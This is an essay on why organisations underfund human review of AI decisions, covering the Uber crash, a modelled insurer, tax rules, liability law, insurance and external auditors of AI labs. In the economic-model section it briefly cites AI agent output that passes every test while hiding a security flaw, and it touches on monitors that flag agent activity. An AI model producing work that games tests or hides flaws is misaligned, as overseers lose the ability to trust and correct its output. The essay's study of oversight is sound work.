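The NTSB's findings don't explain why Uber removed the second operator from its cars. The cut must have saved a good deal in wages, since Uber still employed 254 operators for 40 cars in Tempe afterwards. Uber's safety record would not have alarmed a manager. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. They had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Those figures would not have included any accidents that second operators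 had prevented.

Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even these few checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked the recordings of this operator, who had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and received a reward for her performance in late 2017. The division also had no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations did that job, and so had to weigh the risks of a testing programme while keeping it running.

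After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* identifies the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight as a contributing factor. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had more control than people in Elish's moral crumple zone usually do, because she could have put her phone away. But Uber had chosen to have her do a dull job alone and had rarely checked how she did it.

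### Slower than the competition

Reviewing AI's work takes time, and competitors may not wait. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that firms feel pressure to deploy AI even where they can't check its work. In an article about their research, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray adds that AI now writes more code than anyone can realistically review, and that the code often ships anyway.

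This competitive pressure depends on how much of the work needs checking, and it is a weak excuse for skipping selective review. The review costs the insurer $40,000 but saves it $21,200, so a rival that doesn't review has an advantage of about 19 cents per claim. Few customers would change insurer over that. Review also delays settlement, but only for a tenth of claims.

The output lost to oversight is a better explanation where people have to check nearly everything. Anthropic reports that business customers who let an automated check approve their coding agents' actions produce about 25% more proposed changes. If the approvals account for all of that difference, a team that keeps approving actions by hand gives up about a fifth of its potential output. A manager would notice this within weeks, but the damage from an unreviewed command might never happen, or might happen after the manager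 has moved on.

Firms facing competition can still choose to fund oversight. GM's self-driving company Cruise was using two operators per car when Fortune reported on the Uber case in 2019.

### A wage bill that grows with the work

Once an insurer has built or bought software, using it on twice as many claims usually far less than doubles the cost. But if the insurer has people review a tenth of its claims, twice as many claims require twice as many hours of review every year. Automation therefore looks like an investment with a return, while review looks like an expense that somebody has to defend in each budget.

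Official estimates can hide the cost of oversight by combining it with other compliance costs. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reports that a 2021 study put the cost of complying with the proposed AI Act at roughly €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or about 17% of the investment in it. That total covers human oversight, training data, record-keeping, information for users, and accuracy and robustness. In its proposal for the Act, published the same day as the study, the Commission estimated that human oversight would cost an organisation using a high-risk system about €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

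At €40 an hour, the Commission's figure covers between 125 and 200 hours of work. The insurer needs 1,000 hours to review a tenth of its claims, and 10,000 to review them all. The figure might be right for a system that makes a few hundred decisions a year, but the cost depends mainly on the number of decisions, so an average per system is a poor estimate for any particular one. A company that used it to budget for oversight could leave its reviewers less than a minute per case.

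### Do taxes favour software over reviewers?

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue that American taxes encourage firms to automate. They estimate that the effective tax rate on labour is between 25.5% and 33.5%, while the rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

In their model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine is slightly cheaper than a worker. If the machine is cheaper only because of taxes, automating the task adds little to output but still displaces the worker. They calculate that the best tax rates, about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, would lead firms to automate about 4% fewer tasks and employ about 4% more people.

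Congress has since reduced taxes on software and equipment again. A law passed in 2025 lets businesses permanently deduct the full cost of both in the year of purchase. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates how much of the return on a new corporate investment goes in tax:

| Investment | Under the previous rules for 2025 | Under the new law |
|---|---|---|
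| Ready-made software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Skills specific to the firm | 1.9% | 1.8% |

The skills spending in the last row would include training reviewers to use the firm's own system. Companies could already deduct that spending immediately, so the law removed a disadvantage for software compared with training. It also partly restored the rules of 2018 to 2022, which allowed full deduction before Congress's schedule phased it down.

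The effect on investment is probably small. These rates apply to the return on an asset, not to its price, so a large cut in the rate can reduce the cost of using the asset only slightly. The Congressional Research Service estimates that this cost falls by 2.3% across all business assets, enough to raise investment by about 1.4%.

Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, denies that the tax code has any general bias against workers, because companies have always deducted wages in the year they pay them, and deducting a machine at once treats it the same way. The think tank ITEP disagrees, contrasting a $500,000 machine, which a company can deduct immediately, with $500,000 of wages over ten years, which it deducts over ten years. But the company also pays those wages over ten years. In both cases it can take the deduction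 when it spends the money, so ITEP's example doesn't show a bias against workers.

Michel accepts that one difference remains in the firm's choice, the payroll tax that employers pay on wages, but says economists generally think workers bear most of it through lower pay. Even if the insurer bore all of it, the tax would account for less than $3,000 of the $40,000 it spends on reviewers, and reviewing would still leave the insurer about $16,000 worse off if the tax were abolished. If the insurer subscribes to its AI, it deducts the fees as it pays them, just like wages, so the 2025 law makes no direct difference.

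Taxes may well affect how many tasks American firms automate, but the harm that the insurer doesn't bear looks like a much more important reason for the lack of reviewers. Acemoglu and colleagues did not study oversight, and cheaper software could even increase the demand for people to check it.

### Regulators with fixed budgets

An organisation has more reason to pay for review if a regulator might discover that it didn't. At the hearing where she described the child benefit cases, Stephenson said that her regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, had received £17.1 million a year since 2012, with a small increase expected for the coming year. That was originally the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. She described the freeze as a 35% cut, and the commission has taken on more duties over the same period.

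The other two regulators at the hearing complained less. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, said that AI was developing very fast but that Ofcom was "resourced to meet" the challenge, with about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. William Malcolm of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said the ICO could always do more with more money but worked within its budget. Only Stephenson called the shortage a significant problem, so Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* makes it sound more general than it was.

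Regulators also have an interest in asking for money, but one with a tight budget will tend to pursue organisations that have no review at all, since it is harder to prove that a review is meaningless. None of the three regulators can require its approval before an AI product goes on sale. Computer Weekly reports that much of their enforcement is reactive, so an organisation can save money on review for years before anyone asks about it.

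### A model of cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini and colleagues bring several of these causes together in one economic model. It arranges all tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and gives each task two costs:

cost to automate = *i* / *K*

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *i* is the task's position on the scale, *K* is the available computing power and knowledge, *w* is the wage, *t* is the time it takes for the truth about an output to emerge, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. A firm automates a task if automation costs less than the wage. It verifies the output if checking costs less than its verification budget *B*, the most it will pay for a check.

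As computing power grows, the cost to automate falls towards zero. If *w* × *K* is 0.4, for example, 40% of tasks are worth automating, and doubling computing power raises that to 80%. The cost to verify doesn't fall in the same way, because it depends on people's time and experience. If firms can afford to verify half of all tasks, spread evenly along the scale, the share of tasks that are worth automating but too expensive to verify also doubles, from 20% to 40%.

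The insurer's doubtful claims belong to this group. A review costs $4 and saves the insurer $2.12 on average, so a profit-seeking insurer skips it. If its budget reflected the harm to everyone, it would be willing to pay up to $21.20 for a review.

The model treats unverified work as an externality. Its size is:

(1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*) × *L*

*L* is the amount of work that AI agents do, *s* is the share of that work that people verify, and *τ* measures how closely the agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 units of work, 60% of it verified and *τ* at 0.9, the externality is 40 units. If the work doubles and the verified share falls to 50%, the externality rises to 100 units. Catalini and colleagues compare this output to a Trojan horse, because it looks useful at first and the damage emerges later. One of their examples is software that passes every test but contains a hidden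 security flaw.

Automation can also reduce the supply of future reviewers. In the model, people gain experience by doing ordinary work or practising on simulated cases, and lose it over time. If AI does half of the ordinary work and nobody adds practice, experience eventually falls by half, which doubles the cost to verify. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where AI replaces work rather than assists with it. This fits their account, but it doesn't show that the remaining staff review less well. Experienced reviewers also speed up automation, because their corrections become training data for the systems that may replace them.

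The model derives three results that are correct but follow almost directly from its definitions. Given its two cost formulas, automation must eventually become worthwhile for every task as computing power grows. More experienced reviewers and larger budgets must increase the share of tasks that firms can verify. The share that firms both automate and verify can never exceed the share they can verify.

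Catalini and colleagues reach their bleaker predictions by taking wages and the verification budget as given, and by assuming that people do less ordinary work as AI takes on more. If firms had to bear more of the harm, their verification budgets would rise and they would verify more. Better tools for inspecting an agent's work could have the same effect, as Catalini and colleagues point out. The model therefore describes what happens if nobody responds to the problem, but it isn't evidence that nobody will.

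The cost to verify is also an odd measure, because it rises with the time until the outcome is known, even if the check itself is quick. A radiologist can read a scan quickly, but a cancer they miss may take two years to appear. Catalini and colleagues reason that whoever vouches for an output remains liable in the meantime. That reasoning fits an investor who backs a start-up better than an employee who reviews claims.

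They also assume that when AI checks AI, shared blind spots make the AI drift much faster from what people want. Models do share blind spots, but in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Whether AI checking is a false economy depends on how well people would do the checking instead.

### When is it sensible to spend less on review?

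That comparison supports the best objection to everything above, which is that organisations may underfund reviewers because reviewers don't catch much. The NTSB wrote in its report on the Uber crash that people are "very poor" at monitoring an automated system for failures. Doctors in the heart-sound experiment mostly failed to notice that their AI had broken down, and in most experiments where the AI was better than the person, adding the person made decisions worse. On this view, a manager who spends the money on a better AI protects the public better than one who hires reviewers.

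The objection is right about much of the review that exists today. The insurer should not pay people to check every claim, because that adds errors, or to sign claims without reading them. Review is a poor investment when the AI is better than the reviewer, the reviewer has no information that the AI lacks, and mistakes are mild or easy to reverse.

Sometimes another safeguard is better, too. The Volvo that hit Herzberg had its own emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the original brakes avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Automatic braking also doesn't depend on an operator staying attentive on the 74th trip. When Uber resumed testing, it changed its radar frequency and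 left the Volvo system on.

But a low detection rate may result from underfunding, in which case it can't justify the underfunding. The Uber operator was alone, doing a monotonous job, and her supervisors hardly ever checked on her. Her failure is good evidence against that arrangement, but much weaker evidence against using two operators whose attention somebody monitors. Similarly, a doctor who signs denials without seeing the medical records will catch almost no errors, however skilled they are. Sweden's radiologists found more cancers with less reading when an AI helped direct their attention. An organisation can often spend less on review in total while spending more on each case that needs it.

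Improving the AI is an alternative to review, but it doesn't necessarily replace it. If the insurer could spend $40,000 to reduce its AI's error rate from 2% to 1.5%, that would prevent 500 errors, compared with 424 for selective review, so the insurer should improve the AI first. If the doubtful claims still contained 60% of the errors, reviewing them afterwards would prevent another 268 errors. At $500 per error, that would save $134,000, more than three times the cost of the review.

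The objection also doesn't specify whose money is at stake. Reviewing the 10,000 doubtful claims is worth $40,000 to everyone together if reviewers catch at least 21% of the errors and wrongly overrule 2% of the correct recommendations. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would catch too few, and the insurer would be right not to use them. But an insurer that bears only a tenth of the harm needs its reviewers to catch 81% of the errors before they pay for themselves. It would therefore lose money on reviewers who catch half of the errors, even though everyone else would benefit.

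The insurer could spend about $4,600 to plant errors among the claims its reviewers check and see how the reviewers compare with these thresholds. It has little financial reason to do so, because it would still lose money on review unless the reviewers turned out to be exceptionally good.

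## What would get oversight paid for?

Airlines, breast screening programmes and listed companies all pay people to check work that is usually fine. An airline could save a salary on every flight by using one pilot, and on most flights nobody would notice. It pays for the second pilot because the law requires it to, and its competitors have to pay for one too.

### Two pilots, two radiologists and an auditor

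| Second check | What compels it | Who pays | Pressure to cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second pilot | Aviation law | Airlines, and passengers through fares | Plans for one pilot during the cruise |
| Second reading of a mammogram | The screening programme's own rules | Taxpayers, in Britain | Too few radiologists, and cheap AI |
| Auditor's opinion on financial controls | Securities law | The company under audit | Wider exemptions and lower fees |

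Pilots, radiologists and auditors can also lose their licences, and victims of their mistakes can sue their employers. Those threats mostly affect how carefully they check, while the rules determine whether anyone hires them to check at all.

EU law requires at least two flight crew on large commercial aeroplanes. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, studied whether one pilot could fly alone during the cruise. It concluded that nobody can adequately show this would be as safe as flying with two pilots in today's cockpits. A lone pilot might fall ill or get drowsy, and would have no colleague to cross-check their actions. EASA may reconsider if new cockpit technology is first shown to help on flights with two pilots. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to remove the person, as Ben Green proposes for government algorithms.

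The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let some Cessna Citation business jets fly with one pilot under certain conditions. It withdrew that permission in September 2026, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance", according to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026). A month later, the head of the FAA supported looking for another way to allow single-pilot flights, according to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026).

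In breast screening, the pressure to automate comes from cost and a shortage of staff. Britain has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs. Each human reading of a mammogram costs about £25 in staff time, while an AI reading would cost about £6, according to Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*. They modelled the lifetime costs and health of women invited to screening, using accuracy results from a Swedish trial.

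| Who reads each mammogram | Cost per woman, compared with today | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Two people (today) | – | 1,545 |
| One person and AI | £31 less | 1,506 |
| AI alone | £160 less | 1,535 |
| Two people and AI | £73 more | 1,491 |

British health economists commonly value a year of life in full health at £20,000. At that value, AI alone is the most cost-effective option. Keeping one radiologist would cost about £128 more per woman than AI alone, or roughly £440,000 for each death avoided. These figures are modelled, and the estimated effect of AI alone on health ranges from a slight loss to a slight gain.

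The health service pays for the radiologists and the cancer treatment, so it bears far more of the consequences of a missed cancer than the invented insurer does of a wrong refusal. Yet removing both radiologists is still the preferred option in the model. Making an organisation bear the cost of its errors gives it a reason to compare reviewers fairly with the alternatives, but does not guarantee that it will hire them.

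New, non-binding Italian guidelines are more cautious. They suggest letting AI choose which mammograms need two readers but advise against replacing the second reader with AI, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*.

After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress responded with a 2002 law that makes many listed companies pay an auditor for an opinion on their internal financial controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) now proposes to exempt companies with less than $2 billion of publicly held shares, up from $700 million. This would exempt about 1,700 more companies and put over $400 million in fees at risk (Umesh, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, 2026). That is about $235,000 per company. New listings would be exempt for five years, even if they were worth more than $1 trillion.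 Companies would still have to assess their own controls (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards*, 2026).

About 81% of American public companies would then not need such an opinion. In the proposal's favour, those companies account for only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects that Congress meant the lighter rules for new companies to be temporary, and that the proposal would make them the default.

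Even where an audit is compulsory, the client can bargain over its price. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) reports that KPMG International threatened to replace its auditor unless it cut its fee, partly because AI should make the work cheaper. The fee fell by 14%, from $416,000 to $357,000. Requiring an organisation to hire a checker therefore doesn't necessarily protect the checker's budget, though the lower fee doesn't show that the audit got worse.

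It also helps if someone has a financial interest in defending the rule. Accounting firms are trying to protect their fees, and the ITF's *Safety Starts With 2*, a campaign by transport unions, calls smaller flight crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation". People who review insurance claims have no comparable lobby.

### When would review pay for itself?

Six-minute reviews of the insurer's 10,000 most doubtful claims cost $40,000 and prevent $212,000 of harm. The insurer breaks even on them when it bears about 19% of the harm ($40,000 / $212,000), but it now bears only 10%. The table shows its net gain or loss from review at different shares of the harm.

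| Share of the harm the insurer bears | Six-minute reviews | Twelve-minute reviews, redesigned screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$18,800 | −$49,800 |
| 19% | $280 | −$22,620 |
| 30% | $23,600 | $10,600 |
| 50% | $66,000 | $71,000 |
| 100% | $172,000 | $222,000 |

The insurer would prefer the better, twelve-minute reviews only if it bore more than about 44% of the harm. A policy that just reaches the 19% threshold would therefore lead the insurer to pay for the cheaper reviews.

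The gap between 10% and 19% is about $44 per wrong decision. If the insurer had to compensate people for their full loss, which averages $500, about 9% of those it harmed would have to claim successfully to close that gap. If only 5% did, the average payment would have to be nearly $900.

### Making someone liable

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) into national law. It revises the rules on defective products and covers those that reach the market after that date. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) explains that software, including AI systems, now counts as a product. A company that makes a defective AI agent, or sells one under its own brand, is liable even if it was not careless.

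This law would probably not lead a European version of the insurer to hire reviewers. The directive covers injury, psychological harm and the loss of private data, but not lost money (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026), so a patient who has to pay $350 for a test would have no claim. A patient whose illness got worse after a wrong refusal might have one, but mainly against the software's maker, unless the insurer had built the software itself.

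The maker would then have more reason to improve the software or make its outputs easier to check. It could also tell customers in the manual to have a person review every output. A contract can't take away the victim's claim, but the maker might hope the warning would help it argue that the product was not defective.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would also have covered companies that use AI. Courts could have ordered them to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that their breach of a duty had caused the harm. A company whose logs were full of 1.2-second reviews could then have had to pay damages. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash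 over AI liability rules*).

Ordinary negligence law could do more for reviewers. The lawyer Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies a test that American courts often use, the Learned Hand formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size:

*B* < *P* × *L*

A six-minute review of a doubtful claim costs the insurer $4 and prevents an average of $21.20 in harm, so skipping it would be negligent. The formula counts the losses of everyone the insurer could foreseeably harm, as well as the insurer's own. It wouldn't require six-minute reviews of the other 90,000 claims, where reviewers would introduce more errors than they fixed.

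Negligence law helps only people who can sue. Members of American employer health plans generally can't claim damages for a wrongful refusal, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Aetna v. Davila* in 2004. They can recover the benefit itself, so an insurer that refuses to pay for a $350 test risks little more than the $350 it already owed.

Htin would hold a company negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the job for human limits or training them on the system's failures. But Htin would also treat compliance with a recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care. Texas already protects developers who follow certain risk management frameworks. Such protection gives companies some certainty, but it also encourages them to produce the documents a standard calls for, whether or not anybody checks the AI's work. The protection would be harder to earn with paperwork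 if it depended on how many planted errors the reviewers caught in an independent test.

### Insurance against AI errors

A company that fears being sued can buy insurance, and Htin argues that premiums can act as a kind of regulation. If good review lowers the premium by more than the review costs, the company has a reason to pay for it. The invented insurer, which would buy its own cover from another insurer, would need a discount of at least $18,800 a year to cover the cost of review.

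Such cover is new. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did at first. The same year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining insurance for AI agents with a technical standard and audits. Other insurers have become more cautious. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

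An insurance exclusion makes a company pay any damages itself, which gives it more reason to review decisions. But if the company can't afford the damages, its victims may get nothing. With flat-premium cover, victims are more likely to get their money, but the company saves nothing by preventing an error.

These policies are too recent to show whether insurance improves review. Much will depend on what underwriters ask. If they ask only whether a person approves each decision, a company whose reviewers approve one every 1.2 seconds can truthfully answer yes. A test with planted errors would cost the insurer about $4,600, and the underwriter could base the premium on the result. But liability insurance pays only what a company legally owes, so it doesn't cover harm that nobody can sue over.

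### Minimum staff and minimum time

Lawmakers could require a minimum number of reviewers or a minimum time per case. The AI Act sets no minimum time, and it requires more than one reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as face matching. If the law set minimums for more kinds of decision, every competitor would have to pay for review, just as every airline has to pay for a second pilot, and a firm would no longer need to show that review pays for itself.

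Lawmakers could choose the wrong minimum. If they required six minutes on every claim, the insurer would spend $400,000 and make 960 more wrong decisions. A rule that two radiologists must read every mammogram would have ruled out the Swedish procedure that found more cancers with less reading. Denmark has also used AI to cut its radiologists' reading by about a third, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

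A minimum makes most sense for the few decisions where mistakes do grave harm, such as refusals of urgent surgery. Organisations could then ask for an exemption if they proved that another arrangement was at least as safe. The case of the Citation jets shows that somebody also has to check whether exempt organisations keep to the conditions.

A reviewer can meet a minimum review time without reading the file. A minimum number of staff is harder to fake, but meeting it doesn't show that reviewers pay attention. Regulators would still need to test what the reviewers catch.

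### Putting review in the contract

Customers can demand review without waiting for a new law. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations that use AI agents secure the right to see incident records, an independent review, and clear procedures for reporting failures. They did not compare contracts to see which terms improve oversight.

A customer could also pay for review in the same contract as the software. Suppose an employer hires the insurer to run a health plan with 100,000 claims a year. Reviewing the doubtful claims and testing the reviewers would add about 45 cents per claim. The reviewers would then be part of a service the insurer sells, so its managers would no longer have to justify paying them in each budget.

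But the employer may not want to pay for oversight. If it keeps the savings from denials, as Cigna says its clients do, it can also gain from wrongful ones. A public body might be more willing to pay if voters held it responsible for the mistakes.

If the contract pays for each signed review, the insurer earns most by collecting signatures quickly. The employer would do better to specify the hours of review and a minimum detection rate, and to have someone other than the insurer run the test.

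### Public test cases and regulators

Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat "ground truth", meaning data that reliably shows what is correct, as a public good. For insurers, that could be a shared bank of test claims with known answers. Preparing 96 claims costs $3,840, so 20 insurers splitting the cost equally would each pay $192.

That saving is small beside the $40,000 cost of review. The main benefit is that a regulator could send the same cases to every insurer and publish the results, so customers and courts could compare insurers. The regulator would have to keep the cases secret and replace them often, or insurers would learn to recognise them and software makers would train their AI on them.

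Regulators also need money to run such tests. The PCAOB, which inspects American auditors, gets most of its funding from a levy on listed companies and brokers, so the auditors do not fund their own inspections. A levy of five cents per claim would raise $5,000 a year from the hypothetical insurer, enough for one test.

A regulator with secure funding can still relax its rules. The PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the SEC approved an amended quality control standard on 2 November 2026.

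### Who pays the people who check AI developers?

The companies that build the most powerful AI models face a few early versions of these instruments. One is Measure 8.2 of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign the code must give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The measure sets no amounts, so it doesn't determine whether Anthropic, for example, has enough people checking the agent activity its monitors flag.

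Some developers have also given outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic likens them to the government examiners who work inside banks. Unlike those examiners, whom a bank can't send away, METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

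OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with four organisations, including METR. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Each works within an agreed scope, so OpenAI has some influence over what they examine even if it never changes their reports.

METR has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. Refusing payment removes the threat that KPMG used against its auditor, but a developer could still decline to renew access. Evaluators who rely on donations also need donors who will keep paying.

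The American government's plan is closer to a financial audit. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary, and each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so a company could hire its auditor and agree the fee before anyone has settled what the auditor must check.
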